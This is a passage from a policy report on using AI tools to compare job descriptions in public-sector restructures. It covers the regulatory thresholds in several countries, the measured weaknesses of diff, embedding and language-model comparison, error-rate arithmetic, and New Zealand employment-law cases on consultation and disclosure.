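These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The Dutch government's planned civil service cuts run well past December 2027, so its ministries may be among the first required to apply the test to a large restructure.

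### Canada, Australia and the United States

Other governments draw the line in different places, and the same position comparison could fall on either side of it.

Canada sets the lowest threshold for bringing a tool under its rules. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it. Since 2023 the directive has applied to internal services, including decisions about federal employees. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, publish the result and follow the rules for the tool's impact level. At the top two of the four levels, a human must make the final decision. A comparison tool used in a lay-off decision would probably be covered, because its purpose is to help the assessor.

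Australia's test is closer to the European one. Version 2 of its Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government took effect in December 2025 and phases in its requirements over the following year or so. For each use within the policy's scope, federal agencies must name an accountable owner, record the use in an internal register and assess its impact. The scope includes uses in which AI could materially influence administrative decisions, so whether it covers a position comparison would depend on much the same question as under Article 6(3).

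The American threshold is the highest of the three. Under the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The memorandum presumes that AI used in hiring, promotion and termination decisions is high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. For high-impact uses, agencies had until April 2026 to introduce testing before deployment, impact assessments, trained human oversight and a way to appeal, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. A federal agency that used AI to decide which jobs are interchangeable before a reduction in force would probably be covered. An agency that used AI only to list differences between jobs for a specialist to check could argue that the specialist's judgement was the principal basis.

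## Comparing position descriptions with AI

An agency that approves a tool only for listing differences still has to decide how the tool will find them. Fire and Emergency New Zealand wrote of identifying similarities and differences, which could mean using software that marks changed words, software that scores how similar two texts are, or a language model that compares both documents and summarises the results. Each method fails on different documents, as running one pair of position descriptions through all three shows.

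### An invented pair

An equipment coordinator at a fire agency has a 400-word position description with ten duties. The agency drafts a new description that keeps eight of the duties word for word. The ninth changes from "Prepares the monthly spending report for the regional manager" to "Reports to the regional manager each month on spending", which is the same work. The tenth changes from "Approves equipment purchases of up to $50,000" to "Approves equipment purchases of up to $500,000". The job's grade rises from 15 to 17.

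The tenth duty differs by only one zero, which raises the coordinator's spending limit from $50,000 to $500,000. Under the old limit they can replace hoses and breathing sets, but under the new one they might commit the agency to a vehicle. They would probably have to know how to run a tender, and a bad purchase could cost ten times as much. The higher grade normally brings higher pay. Fire and Emergency's definition of reconfirmation requires almost the same responsibilities and the same terms, so the coordinator probably doesn't qualify for it.

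That isn't certain, though, because the agency may have raised everyone's spending limit at once, or the coordinator may have approved large purchases for years under a separate letter of delegation. Somebody has to ask, since the two documents don't show whether either happened.

### Marking the changed words

The simplest method is the "compare documents" function in a word processor. The software splits both texts into words, finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. In the coordinator's ninth duty, that series is "the regional manager", so the software marks the other six words. It also marks one word in the tenth duty (the dollar figure) and one in the grade line. Eight words out of 400 have changed, which makes the descriptions 98% the same.

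Six of those eight words belong to the harmless rewording. The method gives every word equal weight, so the 98% doesn't measure how much the job has changed. But it produces the same result every time and always marks a changed figure, so it is a good first check if the agency wrote the new description by editing the old one. If the agency wrote it from scratch or moved it to a new template, the software marks nearly everything and the adviser has to read both documents anyway.

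### Scoring similarity with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The 24 embedding models that Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested produce between 384 and 4,096 numbers per text. Developers train such models so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts, the software treats each list as an arrow in space and calculates the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

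cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the length of the first arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the cosine is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96.

The score measures how close two texts are in the space the model learned. This closeness mostly reflects topic and phrasing, not the share of duties that match. MBIE treats a job as very similar if its content changes by no more than 5%, but a cosine of 0.95 doesn't show that a job meets that limit. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026), which compared three set-ups for matching applicants to vacancies, notes that each underlying model has its own range of scores. A cut-off chosen for one model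 may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

Small but important changes in wording barely change the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one has "may" and the other "may very well". They score 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

Embedding models are particularly weak at comparing numbers, which matters for the coordinator's spending limit. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models chose the right answer 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Opitz and Michail tested measurements of length, mass, volume and time. Two popular models rated 2.5 metres as more like 7.5 metres than like 3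 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike as text. Neither study used spending limits, but models may make the same mistake with "$50,000" and "$500,000", which also look very alike.

A similar problem arises in predicting job grades. Jalilian, van Weeren and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Job Evaluation with Data Augmentation and Text Classification*, predicted grades from job advertisements held by a global HR organisation. A model based on weighted word counts was wrong by about 0.19 of a grade on average, and the best model based on embeddings by about 0.40. They think embeddings smooth over words such as "senior" that carry much of the information about grade.

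*A Benchmark and Field Study on the Use of LLMs and RAG* (Ferranti, Mild and Sobernig, 2026) contains the nearest test to a restructure. It tried nine similarity measures on 53 job descriptions from the Austrian federal administration. Texts about the same job were compared with each other, with text from an unrelated job such as a lifeguard's, and with text that had nothing to do with work, such as a bedtime story. The best measure put 96% of the comparisons of tasks in the right group, but only 77% of those for activities. It rarely misclassified the bedtime story, and most mistakes were between the same job and an unrelated one. In one analysis, 55 of 265 pairs of activities from unrelated jobs were rated highly similar. A restructure requires a much finer distinction, between two versions of one job.

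Scoring duties one at a time would stop unchanged duties from hiding a changed one, but the software would have to pair old and new duties correctly. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes a system that matches sentences in job advertisements to standard task descriptions. About 85% of the matches it kept were right, but it found only 56% of the true ones. In a restructure, a missed match would look like one duty removed and another added.

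Embeddings are better suited to an earlier step. If a new structure has hundreds of positions and nobody is sure which old job each came from, similarity scores can produce a shortlist of possible matches for an adviser to read.

### Asking a language model for a table

With a language model, the adviser can ask for evidence instead of a score. The prompt contains both documents and tells the model to fill in a table covering duties, skills, authority, reporting line and conditions. Each entry must quote both documents exactly, or read "not stated" if a document has nothing on the point. The prompt forbids an overall verdict. For the equipment coordinator, a good output would include these rows:

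| Heading | Current description | New description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | "Prepares the monthly spending report for the regional manager" | "Reports to the regional manager each month on spending" | Wording only |
| Skills | "Experience in managing suppliers" | "Experience in managing suppliers" | None |
| Authority | "up to $50,000" | "up to $500,000" | Limit is ten times higher |
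| Reporting line | "Regional manager" | "Regional manager" | None |
| Conditions | "Grade 15" | "Grade 17" | Two grades higher |

The model has matched the two versions of the ninth duty despite their different wording, and has put the spending limit on a separate line. Unlike the other two methods, it also gives the reader reason to ask, from the skills row, why a job with ten times the spending authority needs no new skills. Perhaps whoever drafted the description forgot to update that part.

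An ordinary text search can catch some errors by checking whether each quotation appears in its document, which takes seconds and needs no AI. The search won't reveal missing rows, but the adviser can find these by counting. If the current description lists ten duties, there should be ten rows, and any duty without a row needs checking.

### Faults in the documents

All three methods assume that the documents describe the jobs. Ferranti and colleagues found that Austrian ministries often keep job descriptions as separate Word or PDF files with no systematic version control, and that many aren't digitised. Employees usually write their own and supervisors review them, so structure, terminology and detail vary. New Zealand agencies may keep better records, but any long-lived organisation is likely to have some descriptions that nobody has updated for years.

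An outdated position description can make an earlier change look like part of the restructure. If the coordinator's description dates from 2019 and a letter raised their limit to $500,000 in 2023, the comparison shows a tenfold increase in authority that happened three years before the restructure.

Comparing position descriptions can miss a real change in a job if some of the work was never written down. For example, a coordinator might also run the weekend on-call roster, which takes a day a week and appears in neither document. If the new structure moves the roster to another team, the coordinator loses a fifth of their work, and no tool that compares the documents will detect it. The staff question at Fire and Emergency was partly about this problem. A better prompt can't help, because the information isn't in the documents. The coordinator and their manager have it, so the agency should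 ask both to correct the current description before anyone compares it with the new one.

Job titles can't substitute for position descriptions. Birch (2026) reports in *Using AI to take on the HR Analytics Challenge* that 435 employees at Metro Nashville Public Schools in Tennessee had "Specialist" in their titles, spread over 24 pay grades.

The hardest problem in Fire and Emergency New Zealand's case was comparing full descriptions with summaries, because the agency had put off writing full descriptions of the new jobs until after its final decisions. It later added provisional grades to the summaries for new and significantly changed roles but put the pay ranges behind a link, so anyone who pasted only the text of a summary into an AI tool would have left out the pay.

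Using a summary can make a job seem to have changed more or less than it has. If the coordinator's full description lists ten duties and the summary of the new job lists five, a tool that treats every unmentioned duty as removed will report that half the job has gone. That is twice what MBIE allows even for reassignment, although nothing may have changed. A summary line such as "Manages equipment purchasing" would hide the change in the purchasing limit, the most important change in the job, because it describes a limit of $50,000 and a limit of $500,000 equally well.

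The best remedy is to draft the full descriptions earlier, as NZTA does for its consultation packs. Failing that, the agency can keep "not stated" separate from "removed" in the table and ask whoever designed the new job about every "not stated". It should also repeat the comparison with the full description before it places anyone. That would still be late for some people, because the agency will already have told them the proposal affects them.

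### Missed and invented differences

Even with perfect documents, language models are worse at noticing deleted text than added text. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored 71% on F1, which combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Three of the models were also tested with lines added instead, and all scored at least 86%. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, and agencies usually remove only a few lines when they edit a job description.

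Those models are now old, but the weakness has lasted. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. They measured how often a model gave the faulty note the worse score, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. Across eight set-ups of the model, the figure was 79–94% for additions or alterations and 50–63% for omissions. Fox works for a company that sells AI evaluation, but the result fits the earlier one. All eight set-ups had the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a current model that reasons at length may do better.

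Both position descriptions give a figure for the coordinator's spending limit, and the figures differ, so a language model would probably detect the change. It would be more likely to miss the change if the new description left out spending authority altogether.

Fox and colleagues found that rewording the question and taking several votes hardly helped. The model did better when it first listed every fact in the source and then checked whether each one was in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct ones. For a position description, the equivalent is to list every duty and power in the current document and look for each in the new one. This should be easier than it was for medical notes, since a position description is short and often already a list.

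A fixed template would probably help too. Fu and colleagues found that models were much better at detecting missing text when a placeholder marked each gap. A heading such as "Spending authority" with nothing under it marks a gap in the same way, for human readers as well.

Where a difference appears may also affect whether a model finds it. In *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) asked models to mark differences in meaning between different language versions of 224 Swiss government web pages. The models marked too few, especially towards the end of a page and in the second of the two documents. Comparing texts across languages is harder than comparing two English job descriptions, and the models are again old ones. Still, if an agency's template puts authority and conditions last, it would be sensible to compare those parts separately.

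Whoever compares two position descriptions must notice each change and see why it matters. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system for reviewing contract revisions that struggled with changes such as a larger budget or a new milestone date. Much newer models still make similar mistakes. For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues took 1,858 research plans from published papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each. The typical edit changed 2% of the text, the same share as in the coordinator's description. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder plan each time. Anthropic's Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The test excluded pairs that a panel of models found easy, so a model should do better on ordinary documents. But failing on about one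 in five small, consequential edits is too often for a tool to decide alone whether a job has materially changed.

Models also report errors that aren't there. When Fox and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete, the model flagged about 32% of the correct notes. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, a model justified its choice with an incorrect quotation, which it presented as recalled from the original paper. A text search would catch a false quotation in a comparison table, but not a real quotation with a wrong interpretation beside it, such as "now manages staff" next to a line about managing suppliers.

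### Document order and repeated runs

An adviser has to put one document first in the prompt, and this arbitrary choice can change the answer. In *Tampered ML*, an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, chose the sounder plan about 66% of the time when the researchers counted each order separately, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. If *x* is the percentage of pairs it got right in just one order, then 43 + *x*/2 = 66, so *x* is about 46. The model's answer therefore depended on which plan came first for nearly half the pairs. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives roughly a sixth to a fifth.

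Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed. When the models were prompted to reason step by step, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 5.1 percentage points for the smallest model and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, one of the largest. Position had almost no effect on models built to reason at length.

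The two studies used different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that can answer a question can pick out the right answer in any of four positions. Weighing two nearly identical documents is harder, and Ebadian and colleagues found order effects in that task even in models that reason at length. Comparing position descriptions is more like the second task. A simple precaution is to run every comparison twice, reversing the order of the documents the second time, and keep every difference that appears in either run.

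The answer can also change when the prompt stays the same. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Setting it to zero is meant to remove that randomness but doesn't remove all of it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, a small OpenAI model gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs and a small Llama model in about 9%. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new output.

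Much of this variation is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Opus 4.6 wrote between six and 11 different versions of the same program at temperature zero, and all of them worked. In a restructure, variation matters if it changes the list of differences rather than just the phrasing. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the verdict on a note was the same across runs 93.2% of the time. If 700 position comparisons varied at that rate, about 48 employees' results would depend on which run the adviser kept.

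Those 48 would not be a random selection. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, explains that the variation left at temperature zero occurs on items where the model's top two options are nearly tied. In a restructure, those could well be the borderline jobs, where a wrong finding is most likely to change someone's status. An agency can therefore run each comparison three times and have a person review any jobs with conflicting results first. Agreement between the runs is less informative, since a model can miss the same deleted duty all three times.

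### A test plan

None of these studies gives the error rate for a particular agency's tool on its own documents. To estimate that, the agency has to run a test:

1. Fix the prompt, the product and the model version.
2. Take a sample of real pairs from every branch, including some badly written descriptions. Two advisers compare each pair without seeing the tool's output, and a third settles their disagreements.
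3. Add pairs with planted changes, such as a deleted duty, a higher spending limit or a different grade.
4. Run every pair three times in each order.
5. Count missed changes and false alarms separately for duties, skills, authority, reporting line and conditions.

The advisers' answers won't be perfect either. In Nashville, Birch's HR experts agreed with one another on 82% of job classifications, and the AI system built for the school district matched the benchmark for 76–79%. Comparing two versions of a job is a different task from classifying one, but experts will sometimes disagree on that too. The agency should keep a list of the pairs its advisers disputed, because the tool's answers on those pairs may be marked wrong when they aren't.

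Planted changes have a known correct answer, but they must be made carefully. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the rejected attempts, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A position description can also repeat information, so deleting "supervises four trainers" from the duties achieves little if the reporting line still shows four direct reports.

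### Reading the results for 700 roles

A hypothetical agency has 700 roles, 100 of which have materially changed. The tool correctly flags 92 of these and wrongly flags 60 of the 600 unchanged roles.

| | Tool flags a change | Tool reports no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materially changed | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Unchanged | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 152 | 548 | 700 |

Recall is the share of real changes that the tool catches:

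92 ÷ (92 + 8) = 92%

Precision is the share of its flags that are right:

92 ÷ (92 + 60) = 60.5%

Precision and recall are both necessary, because a tool could have perfect recall by flagging all 700 roles, which would be useless, or perfect precision by flagging only one obvious change. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a program that reported "no change" for every role would score 86%, close to this tool's score of about 90% ((92 + 540) ÷ 700).

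Precision also depends on the share of roles that have changed. If the same tool were used in a branch of 700 roles where only 20 had materially changed, the same error rates would mean catching about 18 of them and wrongly flagging 68 others, for a precision of about 21%. A precision figure from a supplier's brochure, or from another agency's restructure, may therefore not apply. The same is true of a figure from the agency's own test if the sample contains an unusually large share of changed jobs, as it should if the agency wants a decent estimate of recall. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to the full set of roles better than precision does, although they can also shift if the documents differ.

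Sampling error matters as well. A tool that catches 92 of 100 changes in a test could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

The eight missed roles are hard to find afterwards because they are among the 548 that the tool cleared, or about one in 69. If an adviser checks 50 of those at random and makes no mistakes, the chance of finding none of the eight is about 46%. A spot check that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the tool missed nothing.

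### Who is harmed by each error

If nobody corrects the tool's results, the 60 wrong flags become false findings of "different", and people in secure jobs may have to compete for them. Even those who keep their jobs go through weeks of needless worry.

The eight missed roles are wrongly classed as "similar", so the agency reconfirms the people in them despite the material changes. This can deny them redundancy rights, as it could for Ana. Their colleagues may also lose out, because reconfirmation fills a position without competition, and another affected employee might have had a good claim to it.

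The second error is also less likely to be noticed. Employees wrongly told that their job has "significantly changed" have good reason to object, and know the work well enough to explain why. But those told they are keeping their job will probably be relieved, and may not discover the $500,000 spending limit until they start, by which time the agency has filled the other positions.

The prompt should ask the tool for every difference between the two position descriptions, however small, and leave the assessor to decide which ones matter. Assessors shouldn't lean towards either finding, but the tool can lean towards flagging changes because it isn't supposed to make the finding. If a person reads both documents for every flagged role, a false flag takes half an hour to check and harms nobody, provided that the reader spots the mistake. If the tool misses a change, a person might not check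 that role at all.

The agency then has to decide what to do about the 548 roles with no flag. At half an hour per role, reading the documents takes 76 hours for the 152 flagged roles and 350 hours for all 700. The tool saves 274 hours only if nobody reads the documents for the unflagged roles, which include those of the eight people with the wrong result.

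## Telling staff and unions before the decision

Employees know their own jobs better than any assessor, so they can often spot a wrong comparison if the agency shows it to them in time. New Zealand law already gives many of them a right to see the reasoning behind a proposal that threatens their job. Under section 4(1A)(c) of the *Employment Relations Act 2000*, an employer whose proposal would, or probably would, put someone's continued employment at risk must give the affected employees access to relevant information about the decision and an opportunity to comment before it is made.

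Parliament added this rule in 2004 as part of the duty of good faith, which requires employers, employees and unions to deal with each other openly and constructively. A party can face a penalty for a deliberate, serious and sustained breach.

### The Massey University case and the 2015 amendment

Massey University made two senior lecturers redundant in a restructure that replaced several positions with fewer new ones. It told them their scores and why it had not selected them, and let them comment before making a final decision. They also asked for the selection panel's handwritten notes and the successful candidates' assessments, but the university refused.

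The Employment Court of New Zealand's *2011 Decisions of public interest* dates the full Court's judgment to April 2011. The judgment largely favoured the lecturers. According to Scoop's *Employment case sets new benchmark*, employees could see the interview sheets, scores and assessments of everyone who applied for the same role, as well as the interviewers' notes. Macphail's *Update on redundancy* adds that the duty to disclose extended to information in the minds of panel members. *Duty to offer redeployment?*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, describes the judgment as covering almost everything an employer produces in a redundancy process, including working notes and discarded options. That may slightly overstate the ruling, because the Court's view on some of the documents was only preliminary.

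Employers disliked the result. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Disclosure of information and the Duty of Good Faith* (2013) warned that interviewers and referees would be less frank if candidates could read their comments. The ministry wanted to exempt from disclosure confidential information about other people and "evaluative material" about the employee making the request, such as a panel's opinion of them. It consulted other government agencies but did not have time to consult the Council of Trade Unions or Business New Zealand.

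The amendment took effect in March 2015. An employer may now withhold confidential information if:

- it is about another identifiable person and disclosing it would be unwarranted;
- a statute requires confidentiality;
- there is another good reason, such as avoiding unreasonable harm to the employer's commercial position.

Information counts as confidential only if someone provided it on the understanding that it would stay secret. An employer can't withhold a whole document just because part of it is confidential. The list doesn't include the ministry's exemption for opinions about the employee making the request, though an employer could try to withhold them under "any other good reason". The lecturers would find it harder to see their rivals' interview sheets today, but the amendment does little to restrict access to working notes about a position.

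Employers have tried to stretch the confidentiality exception. In 2019 a district health board negotiating to take over a birthing centre in Palmerston North insisted on secrecy, and the midwives heard nothing until the deal was done. According to the Employment Court of New Zealand's *Birthing Centre Limited v Rebekah Matsas* (2023), the Employment Relations Authority answered the centre's excuse by noting that the demand for secrecy came from the health board, which wasn't the employer, and that avoiding gossip could not justify taking away a statutory right. The centre then challenged the Authority's determination. An agency that withheld a prompt because its software supplier wanted secrecy would be making a similar argument to the centre's.

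### Is an AI comparison relevant information?

No New Zealand court or tribunal appears to have decided whether an agency must show employees the AI output used in a position impact assessment. It probably must do so for an employee whose job it proposes to disestablish or change significantly. The assessment helps determine whether they keep their job without competing for it, so it is hard to see how it could be irrelevant. If the assessor worked from an AI tool's list of differences, that list is part of the reasoning, much like a panel member's notes. A comparison of two documents that don't name anyone also contains little that anyone gave in confidence.

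An agency could reply that the finished assessment is the relevant information and the AI output was only a rough draft. That is fair if the assessor read both documents and reached an independent view. But then the agency loses little by releasing the output, and the employee might notice something in it that the assessor rejected too quickly.

Deleting the output also does not settle whether the duty applies, because the Act refers to "information" rather than documents. If the duty can cover what panel members remember, it can presumably cover what an assessor remembers asking a chatbot. Memory is a poor substitute for a saved file, however, since nobody will remember the details of 700 comparisons.

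The duty has a gap, though, because it protects people whose employment is at risk, and someone the agency plans to reconfirm is keeping their job. In the hypothetical agency with 700 roles, the tool wrongly cleared eight materially changed jobs for reconfirmation. Those eight employees probably can't use section 4(1A)(c) to demand the comparison, although the mistake could cost them redundancy pay. They would have to rely on the broader duty to be "responsive and communicative", or on their collective agreement. An agency that wants to find such mistakes should therefore send comparisons to everyone whose job it compared, including those it plans to reconfirm.

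The timing of the comparison also matters. Business Canterbury's *Restructure and redundancy case law development* describes an employer, Mega, that had mostly consulted properly about cutting web developers. The Authority accepted Mega's commercial reasons and noted that it had extended the consultation period and answered suggestions in detail. But Mega had made a critical flaw in the process by applying its selection criteria before it issued the proposal, so staff had no chance to comment on them first. An agency runs a similar risk if it compares every position before telling anyone how it will make the comparison.

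### The ruling against Fire and Emergency

A collective agreement can require more than the Act, and both agreements at Fire and Emergency New Zealand did. The agency had agreed to consult its unions over any proposed change that might affect members' terms and conditions, including whether the change should happen at all and the reasoning behind it. It had to make a genuine effort to respond to the unions' views, "motivated by a desire to reach consensus", but the clauses did not require the parties to agree and preserved the agency's right to manage. Separate clauses let it restructure at its discretion, provided it consulted directly affected employees before finalising anything.

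The firefighters' union, with 1,632 members at the agency, and the Public Service Association, with 380, argued that the agency had consulted too late. In a first determination on 9 February 2026, the Employment Relations Authority held that the clauses neither required nor ruled out talks before a proposal existed. The duty to consult began once there was a proposal, so the remaining question was when the agency's planning had become a proposal. The agency said it had nothing to consult on before it released the consultation document on 11 November 2025.

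The Authority disagreed in its second determination, *[2026] NZERA 161*, on 18 March. The executive team had worked on the plans for months, and the chief executive and the board had already approved them. The Authority thought it unrealistic to expect the unions to meaningfully influence such a plan. In a 2025 case about Lyttelton Port, the Employment Court had said that an employer may draw up a proposal alone if it keeps an open mind afterwards. The Authority distinguished that case because Fire and Emergency had made a broader promise, to consult on whether to change at all.

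The document was about 260 pages long and arranged branch by branch, and the Authority found the key changes "difficult to glean" from it. The best evidence of those changes was a set of slides from 23 January 2026, ten weeks after consultation opened. The slides also set out the financial case in detail for the first time. The agency had known its financial reasons in June 2025, and the Authority said the unions could have expected to receive them at the start of consultation.

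The release was also badly timed. The unions received the document at 5.40 pm on 11 November, less than a day before the rest of the organisation, and after managers had begun meeting affected staff in private. The firefighters' union's annual conference began that day, and the Public Service Association was due to bargain with the agency that week. The position summaries and the list of affected members weren't ready. The agency refused several requests for more time before it extended consultation on 21 November.

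The agency argued that the unions had delayed the process by declining to engage, and that it had to seek consensus only when it responded to their views. The Authority rejected that reading of the clause. It accepted that the agency had consulted employees, consulted again on 12 areas and signalled that it might change or drop some proposals, but none of this made up for failing to consult the unions on whether and why to restructure.

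It reached these findings:

- The agency breached the consultation clauses in both collective agreements. It consulted too late and then failed to engage with the unions in the way the clauses required.
- The agency breached section 4(1A)(b) of the Act, the duty to be active, constructive, responsive and communicative.
- The agency did not undermine collective bargaining, as the unions had claimed. The proposal overlapped with some of their bargaining claims, but bargaining was continuing.

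The Authority said compliance orders, which would force the agency to follow the agreements, were likely to be appropriate. It reserved its decision on the orders because both sides agreed to that and the agency said it would comply without them. It also reserved its decision on costs.

The ruling is a warning to agencies that use AI to prepare a restructure faster, because faster preparation also makes it easier to bring the unions a finished plan. But the Authority did not mention AI, and it did not find a breach of section 4(1A)(c), so the ruling doesn't settle which comparisons an individual employee may see.

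The Public Service Association's agreement extended consultation to "any employment related policy change/development", which might have covered a decision to use AI to compare staff positions. If so, the agency should have raised it with the union before using the tool. Nobody appears to have tested that argument.

### The unions go back

Months of talks followed, and by October 2026 the agency thought the parties had identified and discussed the key issues. Its acting chief executive, Darryl Purdy, said it was now "appropriate to move forward", according to Fire and Emergency New Zealand.

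The unions went back to the Authority and asked for orders to stop the agency from making decisions, dismissing union members or changing their terms until it met its obligations (Tilo, 2026, *FENZ's restructuring plan faces another ERA hurdle*). The board dropped the restructure the following month, which removed the immediate reason for the orders.

The Public Service Association has already cited the March ruling in a case against Kāinga Ora, the public housing agency, according to Inside Government's *PSA takes legal action over Kāinga Ora restructure proposal*. The union called the two restructures part of "a pattern" of agencies treating collective agreements as optional.

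### What a notice should say

An employee can't check a comparison without knowing what the agency compared and how. A useful notice names the tool and its task, attaches the documents, gives the known error rate, says who decides and explains how to correct a mistake. The hypothetical agency with 700 roles could send this:

> We used [product and version] to compare your current position description with the draft description of [new position]. We asked it to list differences in duties, skills, authority and terms. We did not give it your name or any record of your performance. In our test, the tool missed 8 of 100 material changes and wrongly flagged 60 of 600 unchanged jobs. It cannot detect work that neither document mentions. [Assessor] read both documents in full and wrote the attached assessment. [Manager] will make the decision after considering your comments. We attach both documents,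 our instruction to the tool and its full answer. If your position description is out of date, or you think the comparison is wrong, you can tell [contact] by [date]. We will correct any errors and reassess the position before [manager] decides.

An agency should send this only if every sentence is true. If the assessor only skimmed the documents, the third paragraph is "likely to mislead", which section 4(1)(b) forbids.

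An employee whose job the tool flagged wants to know how often flags are wrong. In this agency's test, about four in ten were. Once assessors have checked the flags in the real restructure, the agency can report how many they overturned, which is more useful than the test figure.

Fire and Emergency's answer to its staff, which mentioned only AI help "with wording comparison", covers much less:

| | Model notice | Fire and Emergency's answer |
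|---|---|---|
| Tool | Product and version | "AI tools" |
| Task | List differences under four headings | Wording comparison |
| Documents | Both attached | Not stated |
| Error rate | Test results | Not stated |
| Decision-maker | Named | Not stated |
| Seeing and correcting a comparison | Output attached, with a contact and deadline | Not stated |

The agency's letter to Quicken later supplied some of this, such as the role of authorised managers. But she received it six months after consultation opened, and the agency sent it to her, a member of the public, rather than to the people whose jobs it had compared. The worse problem with the original answer was that the agency gave it only because somebody asked.

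### The European Union and the Netherlands

From December 2027, Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act will require an employer to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk employment system in the workplace.

Article 26(7) requires less than the model notice. The employer has to tell workers that the system will apply to them, but the article doesn't mention error rates, copies of the output or a chance to comment. It also covers only high-risk systems, so an agency that successfully argued that its comparison tool was preparatory would escape the duty. New Zealand's section 4(1A)(c) doesn't mention AI or require notice of a tool as such, but it entitles affected employees to relevant information and a chance to comment, whatever software the employer used.

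National law can add much more. The Dutch Works Councils Act applies to ministries as well as companies, so it matters for the government's plan to cut 25,000 civil service jobs. Article 25 requires an employer to seek the works council's advice on major reorganisations and important new technology, early enough for the advice to substantially influence the decision. If the employer rejects the advice, it must explain why and normally wait a month before acting. During that month, the council can appeal to a specialist court in Amsterdam, which can order the employer to withdraw the decision.

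Article 27 goes further by requiring the council's consent for rules about appointment, dismissal and promotion. A ministry's rules for using AI to decide who stays might well need that consent. But the Act gives councils no say over political decisions about a public body's tasks, except over the consequences for staff. So a Dutch council might be unable to block a minister's decision to cut a service, but have considerable power over how the ministry chose who left.

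### The UK's "AI-enabled" restructure

The British Department for Business and Trade planned to cut its staff from 8,000 to 6,500, according to *DBT’s plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed ‘irrational’* (Dunton, 2025). Its Business Group was to lose 38% of its staff by March 2026. There is no evidence that software chose who would lose their jobs, although the term "AI-enabled" makes it sound that way.

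In *Technology cannot replace trust*, Newman (2026) wrote that the department presented cuts to trade advisers, who help smaller firms to export, as part of a move to "digital and AI-enabled services". Newman, a former adviser, is an officer of the FDA, a civil service union. He objected to using AI to justify removing expertise, but didn't allege that AI had chosen which staff to cut.

An allocation program helped to place people, but it followed fixed rules and wasn't AI. Watts (2026), one of the department's data analysts, describes it in *Can technology improve people's experience of organisational change?*, a post on the department's Digital trade blog. The post doesn't name the restructure, but it quotes a deputy director who refers to "the Business Group process", so it is very probably the same one.

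The program ranked candidates by the scores people had given their interviews and written statements. It broke ties using the preferences of the manager with the vacancy, then those of the candidates. It allocated jobs in repeated rounds until it could place nobody else, then passed the remaining cases to a person. The team chose this method over AI so that the same inputs would always give the same result and staff could get a full explanation.

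The department ran the program alongside the manual method before relying on it. People working by hand made several errors that the program did not. A reviewer overrode the program once, giving one candidate their second choice so that someone without a job could have the first. The program had followed its rules correctly but left that person unplaced when both candidates could be placed. This is the department's own account, which doesn't say how many people were involved.

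The department says it engaged with unions about the program, but unions have complained about consultation on the restructure itself. Bectu's *Prospect and FDA raise concerns over job cuts* (2025) said that managers had reportedly shared consultation papers with staff without union input, and that requests for the rationale had gone unanswered. The Public and Commercial Services union (PCS) also complained of a lack of meaningful consultation. Both accounts may be right, because a department can consult properly about how to allocate jobs after refusing to discuss whether to cut them. Fire and Emergency's unions won their dispute on much the same distinction.

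### Early disclosure or a finished proposal

Employers have legitimate reasons to finish a proposal before showing it to anyone. Staff can't say much about a vague plan, and the courts require "sufficiently precise information". In a 2004 case involving Auckland City Council, the Court of Appeal warned that compulsory consultation at fixed times could be inflexible. Early drafts also frighten people unnecessarily. If the hypothetical agency released its tool's raw results, it would wrongly tell 60 people that their jobs had materially changed.

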